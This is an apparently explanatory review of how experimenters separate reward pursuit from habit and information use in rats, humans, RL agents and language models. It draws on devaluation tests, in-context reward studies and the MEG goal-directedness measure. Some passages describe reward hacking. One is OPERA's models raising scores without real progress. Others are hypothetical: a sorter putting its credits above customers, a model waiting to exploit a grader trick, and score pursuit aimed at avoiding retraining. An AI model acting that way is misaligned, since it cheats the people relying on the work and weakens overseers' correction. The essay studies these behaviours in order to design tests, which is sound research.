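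Recording equipment can also create an apparent burst. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* describes two experiments in which presses seemed to become more forceful once reward stopped. The increase could have come from a change in recording, because the apparatus cut off each reading during training at the force that earned the reward, but recorded the full force during extinction.

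### Slower extinction after intermittent reward

Animals usually persist longer after rewards stop if their behaviour earned a reward only some of the time. *Affective–associative two-process theory* gives one common explanation, that an animal reacts to the number of expected rewards it has missed. An animal that expects a reward for every press has missed ten rewards after ten presses, while an animal that expects one reward in ten presses needs a hundred presses to miss as many.

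Someone who keeps pressing for longer after the rewards stop may just be responding sensibly to how rarely presses paid off before. If each press had a 0.5 probability of paying off, ten failures in a row would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so they would be good evidence that something had changed. If the probability was 0.1, it would take 66 failures in a row to provide the same evidence.

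The effect is clearer in some experiments than in others. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* discusses a mouse study in which one group always got a reward after a 24-second cue, and another got a reward after a 12-second cue on half of the trials. Both groups averaged one reward per 24 seconds of cue. The study concluded that intermittent reward slowed extinction, but the continuously rewarded mice had responded more from the start and never dropped below the other group, so it is hard to say which group extinguished faster. *Probability and Rate* reports two further experiments that controlled the rate of reward and did not find the effect. Earlier runway studies in mice found it but did not control the rate.

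Psychologists have offered emotional and non-emotional explanations. The review *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* includes one theory that animals learn to respond while frustrated and another that they learn a run of failures tends to end in reward. *Avian Emotions* describes a simpler mechanism that can operate when trials follow each other closely. An animal on intermittent reward learns to respond whether it remembers a recent reward or a recent failure, so extinction is much like its training. An animal that was always rewarded has never had to respond just after a failure, so extinction is unfamiliar.

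Even a simple program can show the effect. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites an agent built by Redish and colleagues that used the time since its last reward to infer whether it was in training or in extinction. The agent persisted longer after intermittent reward. A warehouse could use the same principle by training its agent with a display that is dark half the time. The agent should then cope better when the display fails for good.

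### Persistence and collapse

An animal that keeps pressing after the reward stops does not necessarily want the reward more than one that quits. *Rats Lacking the Dopamine Transporter Display Inflexibility in Innate and Learned Behavior* compared normal rats with rats lacking the protein that clears dopamine away after its release. While each food reward required three more presses than the one before, the two groups worked about equally hard. When the food stopped, the normal rats significantly reduced their effort ($p < 0.01$), but the rats without the protein did not, and they ended up pressing significantly more than the normal rats ($p < 0.001$). If persistence measured wanting, the two groups should also have differed while food was available.

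*Social defeat-induced anhedonia* reports a similar mismatch. The study used defeat by other rats to try to induce anhedonia, a loss of interest in rewards. When a single response earned sugar solution, the defeated rats responded as much as the controls. Once the sugar stopped, the controls' responding levelled off after the first two of nine daily sessions, while the defeated rats persisted longer.

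The result of the comparison can also depend on the session. *Extinction learning deficit in a rodent model of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder* compares two strains over two 65-minute extinction sessions. The strain used to model the disorder responded more than the other in the first session ($p = 0.008$), but the difference was not significant in the second ($p = 0.152$).

A system that pursues reward has good reason to stop at once if it knows that no more is coming, but it would continue if it thought the reward might return. A habitual system would continue until learning weakened the habit, and a system that cared about the parcels would continue because they still needed sorting. Persistence alone is therefore not enough to tell these three cases apart.

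A collapse after the signal is removed is no easier to interpret, because habit, lost information and pursuit could each explain it, just as they could explain the sorter's drop. Experiments in which animals seek a drug while a signal indicates that it is unavailable remove some of this ambiguity.

### Scores in a language model's context

Experimenters can remove a score from a language model's *context* without changing the model's weights. The context is the text the model reads before it answers, and it can include earlier attempts at the same task, each with a score. Some researchers call improvement from such a record *in-context reinforcement learning*.

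In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. GPT-4.1, under a different prompt, also scored each step of a solution from 0 to 3, and both the attempts and the scores went into the context. The model solved 90% of the problems at least once. When it made separate attempts without this record, and the experimenters used a correct answer checker to pick the best one, it solved 49%.

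The model also performed worse when Song and colleagues set every score to 0, and when they hid the scores and just asked for answers unlike the earlier ones. Neither change completely isolates the effect of the scores. Zeros imply that every attempt failed, which may be false, and when the researchers hid the scores, they also dropped the instruction to build on the best attempts.

In a further experiment, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training had ended. It kept recovering more of the real wording over 200 rounds, while simply drawing more samples soon stopped helping. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so this is better evidence that it used the scores. However, the experiment measured recall, which a model could partly raise by writing longer text.

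Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a more direct removal test. They gave models their earlier attempts with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or no scores. The tasks were two sets of programming problems, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. In the main test, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.5-9B improved about as much with random scores or no scores as it did with true scores. With reversed scores, it did slightly worse on the programming tasks, but still much better than with no record of its earlier attempts.

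| Task | True minus random scores (95% interval) | True minus no scores (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.028 (-0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (-0.064 to 0.091) |
| HumanEval+ | 0.005 (-0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (-0.056 to 0.130) |

These figures are differences in the share of software tests that the model's programs passed. They are small, but the intervals are wide because each set has 40 tasks. On HumanEval+, a true score could still raise the share of tests passed by as much as 13 percentage points.

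As the record grows, the attempts in it come to differ between conditions, which makes the effect of the scores harder to isolate. Kwon and colleagues therefore also fixed the record at five attempts and changed only the scores, for six models and 60 problems. Of the 360 model-problem combinations, 213 showed no improvement, 133 improved without needing the true scores, and only 14 did better with true scores than with both random and reversed ones. The classification is slightly biased against finding that true scores matter, since it counts a tie as not needing them.

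The models mostly seem to have copied programs from the record. Without the record, Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a program matching one in the stored set 16.3% of the time. Showing it the stored programs without scores raised this to 34.3%. Adding true scores made it copy the best program more and the worst one less, but the worst program, even with its low score attached, still appeared more than three times as often as without the record. Moving the best program to the end of the record had a much larger effect than any change of score.

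The two studies are partly compatible. A model can beat separate attempts because it sees its earlier work, regardless of the scores shown with it. Song and colleagues also scored individual steps in the Game of 24, so their scores could show where a solution went wrong, while Kwon and colleagues' programming scores covered whole attempts. Kwon and colleagues tested no models above 100 billion parameters, nor any trained specifically to learn from rewards in their context. Such training may matter. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied networks trained this way and found that reward information sometimes moved the rewarded place farther from other places in the network's internal map.

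On the tasks where removing the displayed score barely lowered performance, the models depended on it very little. We can't infer from this whether the same models pursue the approval of a grader used in their training, because a number that an experimenter types into a prompt is a different signal from the reward that shaped the weights.

### Replacing the score with a written report

When a score disappears, a system that used it as information and a system that pursued it both lose something. The substitution test proposed here gives the information back but withholds the score. The engineer fixes the sorter's weights and leaves the display dark. After each parcel, the camera sees a short written report, such as "that parcel went to the wrong chute". The old display also moves to one side, where the agent can check it for a score only by turning its camera. (The agent has to be able to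 read, so in practice this is a test for language models or for a sorter that contains one.)

If accuracy recovers from 70% to 93%, the agent was using the score as information. The remaining two-point gap from 95% needs no special explanation, because with 1,000 parcels in each condition the standard error of the difference is about one point. If the agent also keeps turning to look for the score, even though the report already contains what it needs for sorting, it is more likely to be pursuing the score.

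| Accuracy with the report | Looks for the score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Rarely | The score was information |
| 93% | Often | The score was information, and the agent may also pursue it |
| 70% | Rarely | Habit tied to the lit display, or a report the agent cannot use |
| 70% | Often | Pursuit, or a report that lacks something the score supplied |

The agent may turn its camera to the panel out of habit or to check the report, so looking does not prove pursuit. A second panel that has never shown a score would serve as a control, like a sham button. If the agent looks at both panels equally often, the score is probably not what attracts it.

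If the report named the correct chute, the agent could find a moved chute after one miss and might do better than 95%. That would show that it can follow directions, but not how it had used the score. A report that only marks each parcel right or wrong gives the same information as the score, but it is nearly a score in words, and an agent that wanted approval could start to pursue the word "right". Recovery alone therefore cannot rule out pursuit, so the test also needs the panel at the side.

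Some published experiments come close to this design. Kwon and colleagues replaced both the attempts and the scores with a written reflection on what had gone wrong, and on ScienceWorld the model did about as well as it had with true scores. But random scores had worked just as well, so this doesn't show that the reflection can make up for losing a useful signal. They also tried replacing the numbers with words from "failure" to "success". Reversing the words hurt performance on ScienceWorld, while reversing the numbers had made no clear difference. A written report might therefore help only because the model uses words better than numbers, so the experimenter should first check that the numbers had an effect. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models on repeated attempts with feedback after each failure, also shows that the kind of feedback changes how they revise their answers.

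In *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four language models ran simulated optical experiments, such as shaping a beam of light. They saw either a performance score alone or the score plus measurements of what was physically wrong. With the score alone, 23.6% of decisions raised the score without improving the experiment, compared with 0.9% when the measurements were added. When the models were instructed to put the score first, these figures rose to 39.0% and 1.9%.

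The drop from 39.0% to 1.9% suggests that many of those decisions came from missing information, so the 39.0% is weak evidence that the models cared about the score. They could still see the score and were still told to raise it. Perhaps the measurements helped them find actions that improved both the score and the experiment. The models reached and held their targets in 75.8% of problems with the real measurements, and in at most 60.1% under any of the four main alternatives, one of which supplied meaningless numbers in the same format. Since Xu and colleagues never hid the score, their experiment could not show whether a model would go looking for it.

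## Changing what the outcome is worth

When the sorter's display goes dark, the agent may lose a familiar cue, a source of information or something it wanted. Psychologists use a test called *outcome devaluation*, which keeps the cues in place and changes only how much the subject values the thing it works for. An animal that presses a lever because it expects food and wants it should press less once the food is worthless to it. If the sight of the lever simply triggers the press, the food's value should make no difference.

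Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and got the other regardless of what they did. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session. Then, with no lever present, the experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the method, in which the rat eats the food and an injection of lithium chloride makes it ill. Finally, the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

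In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Pressing the lever had never given the rats a food they disliked. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. This is pursuit, though of food rather than a score. The rats did not stop pressing entirely. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson recalled in 2016 that some of the pressing seemed unaffected by the devaluation, and that the researchers had suspected habit.

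### Why the lever must deliver nothing

Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a rat and every press delivers one. A learner that stores action values, like the Q-learning sorter, ends training with a value of 10 for pressing. A planner stores the chance that a press delivers a pellet, which is 1, and the worth of a pellet, which is 10. It multiplies the two each time it chooses.

Illness now reduces the worth of a pellet to 0. The planner then calculates $1 \times 0 = 0$, so it has no reason to press. The learner's stored value is still 10, because only pressing can revise it and the learner has not pressed since the illness.

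If the lever delivers pellets during the test, this difference soon becomes hard to see. Each press brings the first learner a pellet worth 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1, ten presses cut the stored value to 3.5. An observer would see a rat working less for a food it dislikes and might wrongly conclude that it had looked ahead. If the lever delivers nothing, the stored value falls just as fast, but it falls equally in rats that still like the food, so the two groups should press equally if pressing is a habit.

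| Learner | Pellet | Value of pressing at the start of the test | After 10 presses without pellets | After 10 presses with pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores action values | Still good | 10 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Stores action values | Devalued | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Planner | Still good | 10 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Planner | Devalued | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The planner in this table lowers its estimate of the lever's reliability at the same rate of 0.1.)

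Real rats can behave like the learner that stores action values. In *Stimulus control of habits*, one group of rats developed an aversion to sucrose pellets after lithium injections, while a second group received harmless saline. When presses earned no pellets, the two groups pressed about equally ($p > 0.40$). Once presses earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less ($p < 0.001$), so a test run only with pellets available would have missed the habit.

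### When the subject doesn't know the outcome is worthless

A rat may also keep pressing because it has not yet discovered that the food is bad. Balleine and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sugar solution in a single session and then became ill. The rats pressed less only if they could taste the sugar again before the test. Robert Rescorla, working with hungry rats, found a reduction without this second taste.

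To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues looked at how close an action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and gave them sugar only after the second. Half the rats received the lithium injection right after the session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In the next day's test without sugar, the rats injected right away performed the second action less than the other rats ($F(1,14) = 11.9$) but the first action about as often ($F < 1$).

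In another experiment, all the rats received the immediate injection, and half tasted the sugar again before the test. The extra taste significantly reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action right next to the reward is partly an automatic reaction to cues that predict the reward, while an action further away depends on the value the animal has experienced.

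An experimenter who tested only the first action, without the extra taste, could have mistaken that action for a habit. So a devaluation test needs a check that the subject knows the outcome has lost its value.

### The dispute over practice

Adams reported in 1982 that practice can make an action insensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) says animal research shows that rats work less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing for it after extensive training. The usual explanation is that practice turns the pressing into a habit.

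Even in rats, the amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether behaviour becomes habitual. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the opposite result. Dickinson argued in the same year that habits form because a well-practised animal no longer experiences how changing its behaviour affects what it receives, rather than because of repetition itself. In support, he noted that even brief training can produce habits if working harder hardly affects the rate of reward.

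The reward schedule determines how strongly the rate of pressing affects the amount of food a rat earns. If one press in ten delivers food, a rat that doubles its pressing doubles its food. If food instead becomes available about once a minute and the next press delivers it, 40 presses a minute earn hardly more than 20. On Dickinson's account, the second schedule should produce habits more readily, even with the same number of presses.

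For a long time, only one experiment had shown an effect of practice in humans. In that 2009 experiment, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until full. The group with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while the group with three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit's group tried five times to produce such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals in response to signals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist. Longer training made no significant difference to this pattern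 ($p = 0.19$).

A second version used unpleasant noises and tested 72 people, who had 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal. Responding fell by 79% for the disconnected side and rose by 1% for the other. The effect of training fell just short of significance ($p = 0.062$), but it did not grow steadily with practice. If anything, people with 96 trials adjusted better than those with 48. Longer training also produced no stronger habits in a third experiment, which used symbolic coins that lost their value in a "stock market crash", or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. These groups were large enough to make a big effect of practice unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

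Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to repeat the result, but they interpreted the failure differently. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after just one day of practice. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that more practice makes little difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those people still wanted the snack. People who are full can still collect food for later, and some may have stopped eating before they were full because the experimenter was watching. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds worth money, and told participants after training that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. The analysis included 107 people, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again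 had no effect, and most people responded much less for the item that now cost them money. People who hadn't understood the announcement were more likely to look habitual. In data from the two earlier teams, people whose appetite for the snack had fallen least also changed their pressing least.

This makes it doubtful that most people in the snack experiments had formed a habit in a day. It is weaker evidence that habits were absent altogether, because a financial loss gives people a strong reason to suppress a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that people respond habitually when they must answer very fast, and that the same people respond to the outcome's value when they have more time.

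*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the experiment from the laboratory to a game on people's phones. People with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation, as Adams's result would predict. However, the most engaged players, who also got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay sensitive. Practice may produce habits in humans, but the number of repetitions is a poor predictor of who will have one.

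### Making the action unnecessary

*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward's value alone and removes the action's power to produce it. The reward now comes whether or not the subject acts. The action's effect is the difference

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose a rat has a 0.1 chance of a pellet in each second when it presses and no chance when it waits, so $\Delta P = 0.1$. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so the rat also has a 0.1 chance in each second when it waits. Now $\Delta P = 0$, and a rat that pressed only to get pellets can stop pressing without losing any. A rat that presses out of habit should keep going for longer, because its presses are followed by pellets as often as before.

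Some experiments go further and make the action prevent the reward, so that $\Delta P$ is negative. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examined this version, and its negative result adds to the doubts about testing for human habits in the laboratory. The two versions also put different pressure on the subject, since acting is pointless when rewards arrive anyway but loses the subject rewards when it prevents them.

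Animals have to learn the new arrangement by experience, so the experimenter changes their behaviour while trying to measure it. A system that can read can be told about the change instead. In the warehouse, the experimenter could post a notice that every parcel will score 1 today, whichever chute it enters. A sorter that works only for the score would then have no reason to read the labels. A habitual sorter would keep reading them, and so would one that cares where the parcels go.

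### Artificial agents and the coin

The standard devaluation test doesn't transfer directly to most artificial agents. Experimenters can't make a neural network ill, and a fixed policy that gets no information about the change would fail the test no matter how it had learned its behaviour. They can instead separate two things that always occurred together in training and observe which one the agent follows.

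Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent earned its reward by collecting it. The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to run past the coin to the end of the level.

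The training reward had favoured "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally, as in Turner's example of the goal that was always red. Moving the coin showed that the agent had not learned to pursue coins wherever they were. But moving the coin didn't change what it was worth, so this was not a devaluation test. The result also doesn't show that the agent pursued the end of the level, since it may just have learned to move right and jump when something is in the way. Testing it on a level where it has to go left first to reach the end would help to separate these explanations.

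An experimenter can give language models a closer equivalent of the devaluation test by telling them that an outcome has lost its value, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues told their participants. Suppose the sorter contains a language model and earns amber credits for correctly sorting parcels to half the addresses and blue credits for the rest. After a long run, it receives a notice that blue credits will now count against its total. The engineer then hides all scores and compares its accuracy on the two kinds of parcel.

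If accuracy falls only for parcels that earn blue credits, the model is acting on what the credits are worth. If accuracy stays the same, the model may be sorting out of habit or because the parcels need sorting, or it may have misread the notice. Asking the model at the end which credits still count would check whether it misread the notice.

Accuracy could also fall because the model reads the notice as an instruction to stop sorting those parcels. The notice should therefore make clear that customers still need every parcel. If the model then missorts half of those parcels, it is putting its credit total ahead of the customers. That would show that it pursues the engineer's credits, but not necessarily the training reward.

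### Comparing two goals with one formula

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to quantify such comparisons. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), scores how well a proposed goal predicts a policy's choices, compared with random guessing.

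The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each outcome according to the proposed goal. An agent with that goal might be clumsy or skilled, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a policy could achieve. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. From the resulting set $\Pi_U$, they pick the policy that best predicts the real one:

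$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the real policy, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the agent makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For a single decision $d$ in a situation $s$, each policy in the set has the form

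$$\pi'(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $\beta$ represents how reliably the agent picks the better option.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth -1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's choices is -0.50, compared with -0.69 for random guessing, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

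We can compare "maximises the signal" with "maximises the task" using a sorter with two chutes and two possible utility functions. The first function gives 1 for a point on the display and -1 for none, and the second gives 1 for the right chute and -1 for the wrong one. While the barcode reader works, the two functions always give the same value. A sorter that is right 90% of the time therefore has a MEG of 0.37 on both, so its performance is not evidence for one goal over the other.

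Now suppose half the parcels have a red sticker, and the reader gives its point for putting those parcels in the wrong chute. A sorter that picks the scoring chute 90% of the time has a MEG of 0.37 for the signal. It puts only half the parcels in the right chute, so its MEG for the task is 0. A sorter that keeps following the labels with 90% accuracy has a MEG of 0.37 for the task and 0 for the signal.

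The mixture of parcels matters because MEG treats avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it. If every parcel had a red sticker, getting the point would always mean picking the wrong chute, and a sorter that chased points would have a MEG of 0.37 for both goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would solve this by giving a negative value to a policy that does worse than chance.

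Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, MEG, on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the MEG of the best policy for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well on that reward. Similarly, a high score from a lenient grader is poor evidence that a model was trying to satisfy that grader.

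MEG and devaluation measure different things, though researchers use "goal-directed" for both. A sorter that has memorised a chute for every label can have as high a MEG as a planner that makes the same choices. MEG also depends on the situations in which the experimenter measures it. On the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would predict the agent's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that merely accompany them, but leave this to future work.

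Applying MEG to language models is harder still. The experimenter must be able to run different policies in the model's environment, and the computation may become impractical when that environment is large. The choice of outcome also matters. Any policy that always responds the same way can have a maximal MEG for producing its own actions, so, as MacDermott and colleagues note, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

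### Objections to measuring goals from behaviour

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first imagine the mouse in a grid without cheese, where no behaviour gets it any cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is 0 for anything an agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible value, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. This objection seems harmless if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because a value of 0 then means that the behaviour is no evidence either way.

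Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, some ingredient of it or relief from hunger. Each description fits the same run, and an observer can always add detail. The same problem arises when an agent seems to pursue a score, since it might be aiming at any stage of the reward process. Experimenters can separate any two stages by making them conflict, but only if they have thought of both.

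Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Graders can create the same difficulty if developers tighten their checks whenever they catch a trick. A model that avoids the trick today may be honest, or it may be waiting for a chance to use it.

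Rajcic and Søgaard themselves discuss one reply, that measures of goals may remain useful in practice even if goals are elusive in theory. They are open to this, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They also describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that addresses a different problem, which is that a language model may miss a goal because it lacks the ability rather than the motivation. Everitt and colleagues first measure what the model can do, then work out the best result it could achieve with those abilities and compare its actual behaviour with that. This can separate inability from unwillingness, but it does not settle how finely to describe the goal.

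These objections apply less to devaluation because it uses a controlled change to compare two stated explanations. Adams and Dickinson had to choose which foods to compare, but that choice didn't determine which group would press the lever less.

### Which goal is final

A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food after illness has made it dislike that food was working for the food. This doesn't show whether the rat wanted the taste or relief from hunger, because illness would make the food unattractive in either case.

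MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a later outcome $T$ only through an intermediate outcome $S$, then $\mathrm{MEG}_T \le \mathrm{MEG}_S$. If a sorter wants to avoid retraining and can affect retraining only through its score, the MEG for the score must be at least as high as the MEG for avoiding retraining. Instrumental pursuit can therefore look just like terminal pursuit by this measure too.

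An experimenter can instead devalue the later outcome. Suppose the warehouse convinces the sorter that scores will no longer affect retraining. If the sorter then stops turning its camera to find the score, it probably wanted the score for the sake of avoiding retraining. If it keeps looking, it may want the score for its own sake, but it may also be looking out of habit or because it wants its engineers to get their raises. The experimenter can remove each other reason she thinks of, but she can't know whether she has thought of them all.

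## Raising the price of the signal and offering alternatives

Devaluation can show that a rat was working for a food, but not what the rat would have given up to get it. Override depends on what the animal would give up, so experimenters test for it by making the reward harder to get or by making the animal choose between the reward and something else it wants.

### Paying in effort

The simplest way to make a reward harder to get is to require more work for it. In a *progressive-ratio schedule*, each reward requires more responses than the one before. In *Sex-Specific patterns of vulnerability to alcohol addiction-like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for 0.1 ml of alcohol. The number of presses required rose through 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, and kept rising until a rat had earned nothing for 30 minutes. A rat's *breakpoint* is the number of presses it made for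 the last reward it earned.

Breakpoints from different schedules are hard to compare. The mice in *miRNA signatures associated with vulnerability to food addiction in mice and humans* worked for chocolate-flavoured pellets at 1, 5, 12, 21, 33 and 51 responses, and so on up to 5,500. An animal willing to press up to 30 times for a single reward of either kind would have a breakpoint of 28 on the alcohol schedule, after 134 presses and 12 rewards, but 21 on the pellet schedule, after 39 presses and four rewards. It wants both rewards equally, but the alcohol schedule gives it more chance to get full or tired.

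A *demand curve* gives a more complete picture, because it records how much a subject takes at every price. Hursh and Silberberg (2008), in *Economic Demand and Essential Value*, proposed the equation

$$\log_{10} Q = \log_{10} Q_0 + k\,(e^{-\alpha Q_0 C} - 1)$$

where $Q$ is the number of rewards the subject takes at price $C$, and $Q_0$ is the number it would take for free. The constant $k$ sets how far consumption can fall, in powers of ten, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls. Take a rat that would eat 100 free pellets in a session, with $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$:

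| Presses per pellet | Pellets taken | Total presses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 10 | 65 | 645 |
| 29 | 31 | 910 |
| 50 | 16 | 817 |
| 100 | 5 | 544 |

As the price rises to about 29 presses, the rat makes more presses in total. Above that price, the total falls with each further increase. If $\alpha$ were four times as large, the turning point would be a price of about 7 presses.

The product $Q_0 C$ is the total work the subject would have to do to earn as much of the reward as it takes when the reward is free. If the experimenter halves the size of the pellets, the rat might take 200 free ones instead of 100, and earning 200 pellets at 5 presses each takes the same 1,000 presses as earning 100 at 10. A rat that wants the food just as much therefore keeps the same $\alpha$, although its breakpoint for a single pellet would probably fall.

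An engineer could draw a demand curve for the parcel sorter by keeping the display dark until the agent presses a button, then raising the number of presses required for each score. An agent that uses the scores as information should be willing to press many times at the start of a shift, when it doesn't know which chutes have moved, but only a few times once it has found them. An agent that pursues the score should remain willing to press many times all day.

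The agent also has to give something up for each press. Software doesn't get tired as rats do, so a hundred presses might be no harder for the sorter than one. The engineer could make each press use up time in which the agent would otherwise have sorted a parcel. The score would then conflict directly with the job, because each press would mean one fewer parcel sorted.

For a simple learning agent, the breakpoint may reflect only the reward values its designer chose. In Prasad's grid, a drug bonus of 0.05 on every step was worth up to 5 in total. If the goal in the other corner were worth 1, a fully trained agent should accept any one-off penalty below about 4 to reach the drug. Accepting a penalty of 3.9 would therefore follow from the reward settings, even though it would look like a strong craving.

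### Taking the drug despite a shock

When a rat only has to work for a drug, it gives up little except rest. In *Evidence for Addiction-like Behavior in the Rat*, Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004) added electric shocks to the feet, which rats normally avoid. For about three months, they let rats give themselves cocaine by poking their noses into a hole. They then measured three behaviours: how much a rat kept poking while a signal showed that the drug was unavailable, its breakpoint, and how much cocaine it kept taking when each dose came with a shock.

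A rat met a criterion if it scored in the top third of the group. Ten of the 58 rats (17%) met all three criteria, and about two in five met none. The rats that met all three had taken about as much cocaine during training as the rats that met none, so the two groups differed in how they behaved when the drug became unavailable or harder to get.

The 17% is partly a product of the scoring. Under a top-third rule, at most a third of the rats could meet all three criteria. If the three scores were unrelated, about 4% would. The observed share is higher than that, so the three behaviours tend to occur in the same animals. Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues noted that 17% is close to the share of human cocaine users who become addicted, but a different cut-off would have changed the figure for the rats.

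Later studies that used similar criteria also found that only a minority of rats met all three. In *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, which set the cut-off at the 60th percentile, 8 of 43 rats met all three criteria and 15 met none. In *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior*, 7 of 36 met all three. Results on consumption were mixed. The groups compared in the first study had taken similar total amounts of cocaine ($p = 0.84$), as had those in *Cocaine addicted rats show reduced neural activity as revealed by manganese-enhanced MRI*. But in the study with 36 rats, those that met no criteria took significantly less cocaine towards the end of training than those that met all three ($p < 0.01$). Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from exposure to the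 drug.

Group averages from this design can look more impressive than they are. In *A preclinical model for identifying rats at risk of alcohol use disorder*, rats that met all three criteria pressed about 25 times under punishment, compared with about 7 times for rats that met none. But the researchers had sorted the rats partly by how they behaved under punishment, so such a gap was certain to appear.

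A rat that accepts shocks to get a drug may want the drug badly enough to endure them, but it may also feel the shocks less than other rats do, or press out of habit without weighing the pain. In the alcohol study with the progressive ratio, the first press turned on a green light, the second gave a shock, and the third delivered alcohol. A rat got alcohol only if it pressed again after the shock, and it had only ten minutes to learn this. The experimenters worried that one session would miss differences between animals, so they added a test over several sessions. To check for habit, an experimenter could first devalue the alcohol and see whether the rat still took the shocks.

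### When something better is available

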